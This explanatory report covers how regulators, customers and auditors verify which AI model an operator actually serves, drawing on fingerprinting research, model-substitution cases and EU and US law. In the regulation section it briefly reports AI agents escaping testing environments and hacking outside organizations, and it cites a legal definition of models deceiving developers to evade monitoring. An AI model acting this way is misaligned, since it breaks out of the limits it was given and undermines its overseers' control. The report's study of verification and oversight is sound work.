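# How outsiders can verify which AI models an organization is running

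## What it means to run a particular model

Verifying which AI models an organization runs means using tests, records or inspection to establish from outside what software responds to its users and runs on its computers. The organization is the operator, and the outside party checking it is the verifier. The verifier might be a regulator enforcing a safety law, an auditor who certified a model last year, a customer who pays for an expensive model but suspects they are getting a cheap one, or a state whose treaty partner has promised not to run certain systems. Operators usually name the model they run, which is called the declared model. The name alone is weak evidence, because the operator can change almost all of the underlying software without changing the name.

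### From weights to an answer

A language model is essentially a large file of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights in small steps until the model predicts that text well. Llama 4 Scout, which Meta published in April 2025, has 109 billion weights.

To produce an answer, software first cuts the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The serving software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again until the answer is complete. Temperature is the setting that governs how far the draw strays from the likeliest token. If the model gives token i a raw score z_i, the token's probability at temperature T is

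p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose one token is twice as likely as another at T = 1. At T = 0.5 it is four times as likely, and as T approaches zero the software simply picks the top token every time. Operators often trim the list of candidates as well. For its Claude models, Anthropic keeps only the likeliest tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

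Because a model's answers are partly random, the same model can answer the same question in two different ways. Two different answers therefore don't show that the operator is running two different models. A verifier needs to compare many answers, or the model's output probabilities if the operator reveals them.

Running a model takes memory and chip time. Quantization reduces both by storing each weight with fewer bits. *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (Willison, 2025) reproduces measurements showing that Llama 4 Scout used 216 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, 115 at 8 bits and 61 at 4 bits. Using fewer bits rounds the weights, which slightly changes the next-token probabilities. Fine-tuning, by contrast, trains a finished model further on a smaller body of text, for instance to make it chattier.

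Some companies publish their models' weights. Anyone can download and run these models, so a verifier can keep a copy of the declared model for comparison. Closed weights stay on machines that the operator or its cloud partners control, so outsiders can only send requests to the model.

### From a request to a chip

When a user types a question into an app, the app usually puts a system prompt in front of it, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. The app then sends the whole text to an endpoint, the network address of the operator's API (the interface through which programs send requests). Some requests first pass through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which forwards each one to one of several companies that host the model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 29 such hosts on the Chinese platform AI Ping in late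 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Hosts tended to list similar prices for the same model, but they varied much more in speed, the length of text they accepted and how they handled errors.

A safety filter in the operator's system may screen the request, and a router then assigns it to a pool of servers. The weights of a large model do not fit on one chip, so Anthropic spreads them over tens of chips. It also uses three kinds of chip and sells access through Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as its own API. All of this is part of the serving configuration, which is everything besides the weights that shapes the answers, including numerical precision, sampling settings, system prompt and routing.

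### When two models count as the same

By the simplest standard, two models are the same if their weights are identical, which a hash can test. A hash is a short string that a fixed formula computes from a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash, so two parties can compare weights by comparing hashes. An operator can commit to particular weights by publishing their hash, but the hash of a stored file does not show which file is producing the answers.

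A stricter standard requires identical weights and an identical serving configuration. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) uses the strictest version, which includes any component that could materially affect the behaviour under evaluation, even safety filters, serving code and hardware. The third standard requires only that the behaviour be similar enough for the rule in question. Whether a model counts as the same after each of three common changes depends on the standard used.

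| Change | Identical weights? | Identical weights and configuration? | Behaviour alike enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | No | No | Often |
| Changed system prompt | Yes | No | Depends on the prompt |
| New fine-tune | No | No | Depends on the training |

Quantized copies can be very hard to tell from the original by their text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to separate the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, and accuracy stayed around 50%, which is what guessing would give. *KBF* (2026), an audit method based on what a model does and does not know, also did not reject an endpoint just for serving an 8-bit or 4-bit copy. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the rule being checked treats a quantized copy as the same model. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities has good reason to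 treat it that way, but a customer who paid for full precision does not. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of commercial endpoints, penalizes a quantized version only when the seller has not disclosed it.

Changing the system prompt can affect a model's performance without changing its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its programming tool Claude Code that capped the length of the model's messages. Scores on one evaluation then fell by 3% for two models, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days. Filters can make a far larger difference. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for selected security organizations. The two count as the same model if the test is identical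 weights, but they are clearly different systems for the purposes of a rule about who may use AI to attack computer networks.

Any fine-tuning, however trivial, changes a model's hash, so a verifier who relies on hashes will flag harmless updates along with serious ones. A declaration also has to be specific enough to test. Li and colleagues distinguish between a checkpoint (the exact released weights), a named variant (such as an instruction-following version), and the family to which both belong. "We run Llama 4" names only a family, so many different systems would make it true.

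### One name, several systems

Llama 4 is the best-known example. LMArena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks models by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, the name was second in that ranking, but the score belonged to another version. Meta's announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version", though Willison at first overlooked the phrase. Three days after the release, LMArena stated that the entry had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reprinted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

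The site's rules had not ruled this out. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested there before the release, and found no guarantee that a version on the ranking matched the public one. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a company that offers a model there before its public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. The policy sets out no technical test to check this, so Arena relies on the company's word.

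The same model name can also produce different behavior at the same time, depending on the route. In June 2026 a researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests, with the same system prompt and at the same time, to the alias gemini-3.1-pro-preview through OpenRouter and through Google's own API. Eleven other AI models graded the answers. By their median rating, the OpenRouter route complied harmfully with 57% of the requests and Google's with 12%. Two routes within OpenRouter that reported the same dated version also behaved differently, while two batches sent through one route gave closely matching results. The experiment covered one alias, one intermediary and 100 prompts, so it shows that such a gap can exist but not how common it is. It also doesn't identify the cause. Different weights, a hidden instruction or a different setting could each produce the gap, and a caller cannot see what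 OpenRouter passes on.

The link between a name and a particular model weakens further over time, even when the name includes a date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models judge startup pitches whose founders differed only in name and university, then repeated the exercise a year later. One OpenAI model was still available under its dated 2025 name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size, although the prompts were identical to the byte. Facchini attributes this to version drift, a change in how an operator serves the same model, but presents that as an interpretation because the cause can't be observed. In product drift, the model itself is replaced. In one documented case, Google began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash on 8 October 2026.

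Ristea and Mavroudis examined 69,600 readings, taken over two months, of the configuration code that OpenAI attached to its responses. Even the most stable model name with a date in it returned 37 different codes. OpenAI does not document exactly what the code means, so a new code does not prove that the model is new, but the finding shows that a dated name does not always refer to the same configuration.

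### Three different claims

"This answer came from model M" is a claim about a single event, so it can be false even when the operator's general description of its service is true. For example, when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic passed requests on certain subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company's apps tell the user and label the answer, while API customers have to set up such switching themselves, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Even with this disclosure, *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model, because it refused some of their prompts or Opus answered them. If an operator switched models this way without disclosing it, that would be partial substitution, in which another model answers only a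 fraction of requests. In full model substitution, the operator serves a different or altered model under the declared name for all requests.

The claim "the served model is the evaluated model" means that the model running now is the same one that was evaluated earlier. This claim was false on LMArena. Cai and colleagues turn it into a statistical question. Let P_spec(y|x) be the probability that the declared model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) the probability that the endpoint does. The provider is honest if the two are equal for every prompt the verifier might draw, and has substituted another model if they differ for some.

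The false-alarm rate of such a test is how often it flags an honest operator. If the rate is 5%, a verifier who checks 100 honest operators once each will wrongly suspect about five. The test's power is how often it flags a real substitution. A test with a power of 20% misses four substitutions in five, so passing it is weak evidence of honesty.

The claim that no other model is running covers everything the operator owns or rents, and queries cannot settle it. Suppose an operator serves its declared model faithfully but also runs an unreported model on separate machines for its own engineers. Use of a model inside the organization that developed it is called internal deployment. The public endpoint's answers have the same probabilities whether or not the hidden model is running. Any test based on those answers therefore raises an alarm equally often in both cases, so its power to detect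 the hidden model equals its false-alarm rate, however many requests the verifier sends. Evidence about hidden models has to come from the chips, the electricity, the records or the people.

### What a verifier can reach, and whom it faces

A verifier with the least access sees only the model's answers, the same text that any customer receives. The next level adds API features such as temperature control and log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the next-token probabilities. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log probabilities for the top 20 tokens, while Anthropic and Mistral returned none. Both levels are suited to checking whether an endpoint still serves the model that was evaluated.

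The third level is cooperation from the host, which is whoever controls the machines, either the operator itself or a cloud company. The host can supply logs, signed statements about the software in use, or proofs that a particular computation took place. A verifier who wants certainty about one particular answer will generally need this help. The fourth level is physical presence, with inspectors who enter the data centre, count chips and attach instruments. This is the most direct way to check the claim that nothing else is running, though only at the sites the inspectors know about.

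How much a verifier can establish at any of these levels depends on the operator's intentions. In August 2025 a routing error at Anthropic began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers with the wrong configuration, and a later change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The company's own evaluations did not catch the problem, and an outsider would have struggled to catch it too. At 0.8%, a verifier who sent 100 independent requests had a 45% chance of never reaching a wrong server, and one who sent 500 had about a 2% chance. Sending more requests works when the operator is merely careless, because the fault affects the verifier's requests as often as anyone else's.

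A deceptive operator may answer suspected test questions with the declared model and everything else with a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues include this possibility in their threat model. Ristea and Mavroudis add the case of an operator that adjusts a new configuration until it matches the old one on the questions it expects. A test's power to detect faults and honest updates therefore does not indicate its power to detect concealment. Even a well-measured difference in answers does not show whether the operator meant to deceive. Anthropic's misrouted requests, for example, would have looked from outside much like a deliberate partial substitution.

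## What regulators need to know and what they can demand

Most current AI laws apply to particular models, requiring the developer to document each one, assess its risks and report accidents. To enforce these duties, a regulator needs to know that the model in service is the one the developer documented. To enforce rules about a company's internal use of AI, the regulator also needs to know whether the company runs any models it hasn't disclosed. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's SB 53 prescribes a technical method for checking which model is running.

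### What the European Commission can ask for

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. Their developers, which the Act calls providers, must keep technical documentation. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission has enforced these duties since 2 August 2026 through its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers as an escalating sequence. The official texts are the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

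| Article | What the Commission may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the required documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance | At any time, stating its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access through an API, source code or other technical means | When the Article 91 information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
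| 93 | Request compliance or risk-reducing measures, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | When necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After a breach of the Act, a misleading answer or a refusal of access, whether intentional or negligent |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies the access that the Commission can ask for, including the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the operator's own employees have. Where the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it, the Commission can make the operator switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity. Without those logs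 to show it the test questions, the operator will find it harder to prepare for them.

These powers are well suited to checking whether the served model is the one that was evaluated, but they are not enough on their own. The operator may serve the public with different weights from those the evaluators inspect, and it can connect any model to an endpoint set up for the evaluators. They would also need to send requests as ordinary customers and compare the answers with those from the model they were given.

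The Commission's powers are weaker for checking a claim that no other model is running. Articles 91 and 92 concern a particular model, so the Commission has to know that a model exists before it can demand access to it. It could plausibly use Article 91 to ask for a list of models, but that list would be the operator's own statement. The main deterrent to leaving a model out is the fine for a misleading answer, which could reach €300 million for an operator with a turnover of €10 billion. The Commission normally has five years after the conduct ends to impose the fine.

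So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. It sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents hacked outside organizations that summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

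### Whether the AI Act covers internal models

It is also unclear whether the Act applies to the two cases at all. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained access to three organizations during testing. The Act exempts some research, and lawyers told the press in October that this exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

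Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models and systems that are both built and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, makes the most detailed argument that internal deployment falls under the Act despite these exemptions.

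Pistillo starts from the definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it for the developer's "own use in the Union". A company that gives its European staff an internal AI assistant has arguably done that. But the clause on general-purpose models mentions only placing them on the market, so Pistillo also relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under that recital, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market.

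The same recital also contains the best argument for the other side. It exempts a model from the duties if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Much depends on the meaning of "essential". The exemption easily covers an unreleased model that engineers use to summarize meetings, but it is hard to call the model inessential if they use it to write most of the code for the next commercial one.

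Pistillo argues that the words "sole purpose" in the scientific research exemption exclude any model with a second use, and that the Act treats product-oriented research separately. Since the Act defines neither kind of research, Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, which reserves the scientific category for small quantities under controlled conditions. The comparison gives the argument some support, but a court would not have to accept it, and AI has no obvious equivalent of the chemicals regulation's limit of one tonne a year.

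Even if Pistillo is right, the summer's incidents remain a hard case, because both happened during tests and Pistillo places testing before internal deployment outside the Act. The Commission might argue that an agent loose on the internet is no longer in a laboratory test. It might also argue that the duty to assess systemic risks applies throughout a model's life, including during development. Stanciuc, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The second argument looks stronger if the models, or their released versions, already fall under the Act.

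Because of the dispute, a verifier needs to know when and why a model was used internally as much as which model it was. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. To tell whether such a period was testing or deployment, the Commission would need to know which staff used the model, for what work and from what date. Access logs and interviews could help show this, but queries to the public endpoint could not.

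### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally. They must send a summary of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set themselves (Mayer Brown, 2025). The summaries are confidential. Amendments removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

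The law comes closer than most to addressing the claim that no other model is running, but it doesn't require a full inventory. A summary covers the risks that the developer assessed, so it wouldn't reveal a model that the developer never assessed. For public models, developers publish a transparency report at deployment. Large developers also include the results of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This part of the law depends on the served model being the one in the report. The state receives the developer's account of both matters, but these provisions give it no right to query the model or inspect the machines.

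Some of the law's provisions make false accounts riskier. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full versions for five years, according to PolicyRisk. The law also prohibits false or misleading statements, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that large developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. If the developer notices and reports such an incident, the state could learn of an internal model it had not heard of.

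New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A published framework is useful only if the developer applies it to the models it serves, so regulators again need to verify that the served model is the evaluated one. For both duties, the state relies on the developer's own report. The shorter deadline gives the state earlier notice but no independent way to confirm the model's identity.

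Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer may change its models many times between audits, so verifiers need to check that the served model is the one that was audited. An auditor who only reads policies and interviews staff still depends on the operator's account. If the auditor also records a hash of the weights and a set of reference answers, later verifiers can compare the served model with those records.

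### Rules that reach beyond one developer's product

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese AI models with downloadable weights. They recommended barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

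To enforce such a ban, an agency would have to verify that no barred model is running anywhere in the work it pays for. Even an honest contractor's word may not be enough, since the contractor may buy software without knowing which model is inside. The rule would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model, since a list of forbidden hashes would miss every fine-tuned copy. Reference copies of the original models are freely available, which helps the verifier.

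The leading developers have made proposals that would need checks on their unreleased models. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Their suggested yardstick was perplexity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p_t to the token that actually comes at position t, its perplexity over N tokens is

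PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ_t ln p_t)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, and lower values are better.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Even a perfect measure would leave a verification problem. To check a limit on a company's most capable model, the verifier needs evidence that the company has measured that model, so it again has to establish that no other model is running. The verifier also needs the model's probabilities for text that the verifier chooses and that is new to the model. Most public APIs don't provide these probabilities.

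International agreements would raise the same problem between states that distrust each other. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that inspectors check both that the declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The proposal covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and much of the technology it needs does not exist yet. They also note that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, which resembles the EU's fine for refusing access.

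Some proposed rules would reach much smaller projects. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers a draft agreement under which companies could keep serving existing models but not do research to build more capable ones. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight high-end chips to develop, and considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. One of the 28 mechanisms Scher catalogues is restricting chips so that they run only approved models. Inspectors could apply this restriction to chips they know about, but would need whistleblowers or intelligence to find the others.

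### From a rule to a test

To test compliance with any of these rules, a verifier has to write the rule as a claim that evidence could contradict, choose the access needed to check it, and decide which kind of error would do more harm. Take the claim that "the model served is the one that was audited". As it stands, an operator could defend almost any change as still being the same model. A checkable version might read:

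> From 1 March 2028 to 28 February 2029, the operator answered every request to endpoint E, except those it labelled as rerouted, using the weights with hash H at 16-bit precision and the system prompt and filters on file with the auditor.

This wording makes an undisclosed quantized copy a violation, which a regulator may or may not want. The rule also needs a procedure for updates. Otherwise, an operator that finds a security flaw would have to leave it in place or break the rule.

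The access a verifier needs depends largely on whether the claim covers every request. With ordinary customer access, a verifier can compare the endpoint's current answers with a reference copy of the model or with recorded answers. The auditor has to save that reference during the audit, because the operator may later retire the model. Even then, the comparison covers only the verifier's own requests. If another model answers 1% of requests at random, the verifier needs to send about 300 requests for a 95% chance of getting at least one answer from it, and recognizing the other model from a single answer is harder still. To check every request, the verifier needs evidence from the machines that produce the answers. The Commission can demand access to those machines, while a customer would have to negotiate it in a contract.

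The harm from an error depends on what the verifier does next. If it misses a substitution, the public relies on an audit of a different system. If it raises a false alarm, it accuses an honest operator, perhaps over a misconfigured server. Let p be the probability of a violation given the evidence, M the harm from failing to act on a real violation, and F the harm from acting against an honest operator. Acting is worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)F, or

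p > F / (F + M)

If a regulator considers a missed substitution 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary request for information, it should send the request once p, the probability of a substitution, exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If wrongly withdrawing a model would do ten times as much harm as leaving a substitution in place, the regulator should withdraw it only once p exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. A test result can therefore justify requesting information without justifying the model's withdrawal.

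## Identifying an unknown model from its answers

Sometimes a verifier has no declared model to check. A customer may buy an assistant whose seller keeps the model secret, or an agency may want to know whether a contractor's software contains a barred model. The verifier can then only send prompts and compare the answers with those of a library of known models. Researchers use the term "behavioural fingerprint" for an identifying pattern in a model's answers that nobody added on purpose. Closed-set methods always return the best match in the library, while open-set methods can also return no match.

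### Asking the model its name

The easiest method is to ask the model what it is, but a model cannot inspect its own weights. It answers from what it learned in training and from any text the operator has put before the question. If the system prompt gives a false name, the model will usually repeat it. When Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a system prompt with the wrong name and developer, asking for the name identified all three much less accurately. A few answers still gave the real developer.

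Models often get their names wrong even without such a prompt. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that only a minority of the models tested could give their name or origin, and only one gave its exact version. Openchat_3.5 answered that it was ChatGPT, and Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4. This usually happens because developers train their models on output from another company's model. Cai and colleagues also asked four models and their 8-bit copies identity questions, 500 times each. At best, the answers gave the model's family and developer, and direct questions about size or precision got a correct answer less than 5% of the time.

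Wrong answers can still help identify a model, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Asking a model what it is distinguishes Phi-3-mini, which answers incorrectly, from Phi-3-medium, which correctly says it is Phi. Pasquini and colleagues also found that system prompts affected answers to "Who created you?" less than answers to "What's your name?".

### Recognizing a writing style

Models also differ in how they write. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained on many answers that five models gave to the same prompts. It builds on an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its content. The classifier identified which model had written an answer 97% of the time. Its accuracy barely fell when the researchers shuffled the words of each answer, so it must rely mostly on which words a model uses rather than their order.

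The method works less well on closely related models. Cai and colleagues cite an accuracy of around 80% for telling larger models from smaller ones in the same series, but their own classifiers scored only about 50% on 8-bit copies. A customer can therefore use a style classifier to tell Llama from Qwen, but not to check whether the Llama they are paying for has been quantized. The verifier must also retrain the classifier on thousands of new answers whenever they add a model to the library.

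### Choosing questions that separate models

LLMmap needs only eight answers because it uses questions that different models answer differently, but that one model answers in much the same way whatever its system prompt or temperature. The pool of about 50 candidates included questions about the model's training, prompts that mix languages, and harmful requests, which models refuse in characteristic words. A simple search then picked the eight that worked best together. These can include a question that is weak on its own but separates two models that the other questions fail to distinguish.

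A small neural network takes the eight questions and answers as input and outputs the model's name. Pasquini and colleagues trained it on simulated applications with 60 system prompts and varied sampling settings, and it identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. In the open-set version, the network outputs a list of 384 numbers instead of a name, and the verifier looks for the nearest list in a database. To add a model, the verifier only has to store another list.

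LLMmap did much worse in a later test by other researchers. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested it on 12 models hidden behind 18 system prompts, many of them long instructions for specialized assistants. Using a library of 27 models, LLMmap named the right one 36.6% of the time. Its fixed questions were also easy to filter out. One safety filter classed four of the eight as attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and another rejected the questions as off-topic for the service in 133 of 144 tries. The researchers were promoting a rival method, so their test may not have shown LLMmap at its best. Still, a commercial assistant is more likely to have instructions like these than to be a bare model.

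### One-word answers

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked language models trivial questions many times each. Language models are bad at picking random numbers. When asked 30 times for one between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. Bruckner gave 165 models ten such tasks in four languages, including picking a colour, naming a city and flipping a coin. Collecting all the answers cost about $34.

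Bruckner measured the difference between two models' answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities that the two models give answer a, and M(a) is the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a P(a) log₂(P(a)/M(a)) + ½ Σ_a Q(a) log₂(Q(a)/M(a))

The result is 0 if the models answer identically and 1 if they have no answers in common. The median was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 between different models.

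A verifier can accept a claimed identity if the average divergence is below some threshold. With all 40 combinations of task and language, one threshold gave a false-alarm rate and a miss rate of 7.3% each. With eight combinations, or about 120 queries, both were 10.6%. These rates somewhat understate the errors to expect in practice, because the two halves of a model's answers came from the same mix of hosts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the method scored 0.971 in that test but 0.880 when the reference answers came from a different host. Naming an unknown model's family was even harder, and Bruckner's method got it right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

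*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies the exact model by asking more questions, each only once or twice. Its library holds 94 models' answers to 96 requests such as "Name a smell", with eight answers per model to nearly every request. If a model answers "petrichor" where most answer "lavender", it will probably do so again. The method calculates how likely each model in the library would be to give the endpoint's answers, and picks the model most likely to give them.

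An example with two models and invented figures shows how the evidence adds up. Suppose model A answers "petrichor" 40% of the time and model B 10%. Each "petrichor" is then 0.4/0.1 = 4 times as likely under A as under B, and any other answer is 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 times as likely. If k of n answers are "petrichor", the likelihood ratio is

LR = 4^k × (2/3)^(n−k)

With 6 out of 15, the ratio is about 107. A verifier who initially thought A and B equally likely should now be 99% sure of A, while one who initially thought B nine times as likely as A should be only 92% sure.

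Bad luck can mislead the verifier. If A is running, there is a 9% chance of seeing "petrichor" three times or fewer in 15 answers, which would point weakly to B. The verifier is safer asking until the ratio reaches 99 to 1 in favor of either model. If A is running, each answer adds on average 0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln(2/3) ≈ 0.31 to the logarithm of the ratio. Since ln 99 ≈ 4.6, reaching 99 to 1 takes about 15 queries. If B is running, the logarithm falls by about 0.23 per answer, so it takes about 20.

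Parikh extends this calculation to many questions and models. Each model's score is a sum over the endpoint's answers:

score = Σ log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

Here N is the number of times the model answered that question for the library, n is how many of those answers matched the endpoint's, and V is one more than the number of distinct answers from all models. Without the added 0.1, a single answer that a model had never given before would rule that model out.

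Asking ten questions once each identifies the right model 54.5% of the time. Accuracy rises to 92.5% with 40 questions and 98.4% with all 96, compared with 1.1% by chance. A one-line system prompt lowers accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. In a blind test on a second host, the full set of questions correctly identified all ten models.

Parikh then checked 96 endpoints on OpenRouter that offered 13 open-weight models, for $7.20 in total. Ninety-two matched the model they were sold as. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick matched Google's Gemma 4 instead, with Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 models. It also gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and its billed token counts matched Gemma 4's exactly. When Parikh inquired, the seller said it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release, but within a week OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint. Another endpoint, sold as Kimi K2.5,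 matched the older Kimi K2. Other hosts' K2.5 endpoints did the same once Parikh switched off their step-by-step reasoning, so this one was probably K2.5 with reasoning off. Parikh could not resolve the other two mismatches.

Requests for random digits or strings can also reveal partial substitution. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, first measure how often the declared model gives answers that are unusual for it (α), and how often a suspected substitute gives such answers (q). If a share f of the endpoint's answers is unusual, the fraction of requests going to the substitute is about

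(f − α) / (q − α)

With invented values of α = 5%, q = 65% and f = 23%, the estimate is 30%. For pairs of models whose answers differ enough, the method detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. But it flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same model, because random strings are sensitive to numerical precision and serving software. *FLIPS* (2026) treats each configuration of a model as a separate library entry. According to Parikh, it identified 96% of 237 such entries, and 90% when the endpoint could also be something outside the library.

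### Building questions from earlier answers

Li, Zhang and Meng designed AdaptPrint for services with long, unknown system prompts. Such a prompt can change a model's answers so much that they no longer resemble the reference answers in a library, so AdaptPrint starts from the service's own answers.

A separate language model writes a question on the service's subject, such as a product comparison for a shopping assistant. The service and every candidate in the library answer it. The candidates then receive the beginning of the service's answer and continue it from three different points. The right candidate should continue much as the service did. Finally, the separate model writes a follow-up question, which the service and the candidates answer after seeing the earlier exchange. AdaptPrint scores how similar each candidate's answers are to the service's in meaning and wording, and chooses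 the candidate with the highest total.

This takes two queries to the service for each starting question. With three starting questions, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first among 27 in 80.6% of cases and in the top three in 90.3%. With one, it ranked the right model first in 56% to 66% of cases. The best competing method in the test reached 48.1%. That method, from *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), replaces words in a question with near-synonyms and compares how the models' answers change.

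The gap was smaller when the competing methods could use reference answers collected under the other system prompts. With a library of 12 models, AdaptPrint then scored 87.0%, compared with 78.2% for Shao and colleagues' method. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Parikh's 92.5%, which came from models without an added system prompt. AdaptPrint also assumes that the same model answers both queries, so it can fail on services that route requests to several models.

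### An audit of resold access

The largest study of fingerprints in an unofficial market is *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at CISPA, a German security institute. It examined "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. These services use, or claim to use, their own accounts with the developers, and do not document where they send customers' requests.

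The researchers started with papers from two 2024 AI conferences with public code. Of 92 projects that called language model APIs, 21 used at least one shadow API. By searching GitHub for the same network addresses, the researchers found 17 services that appeared in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Four had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

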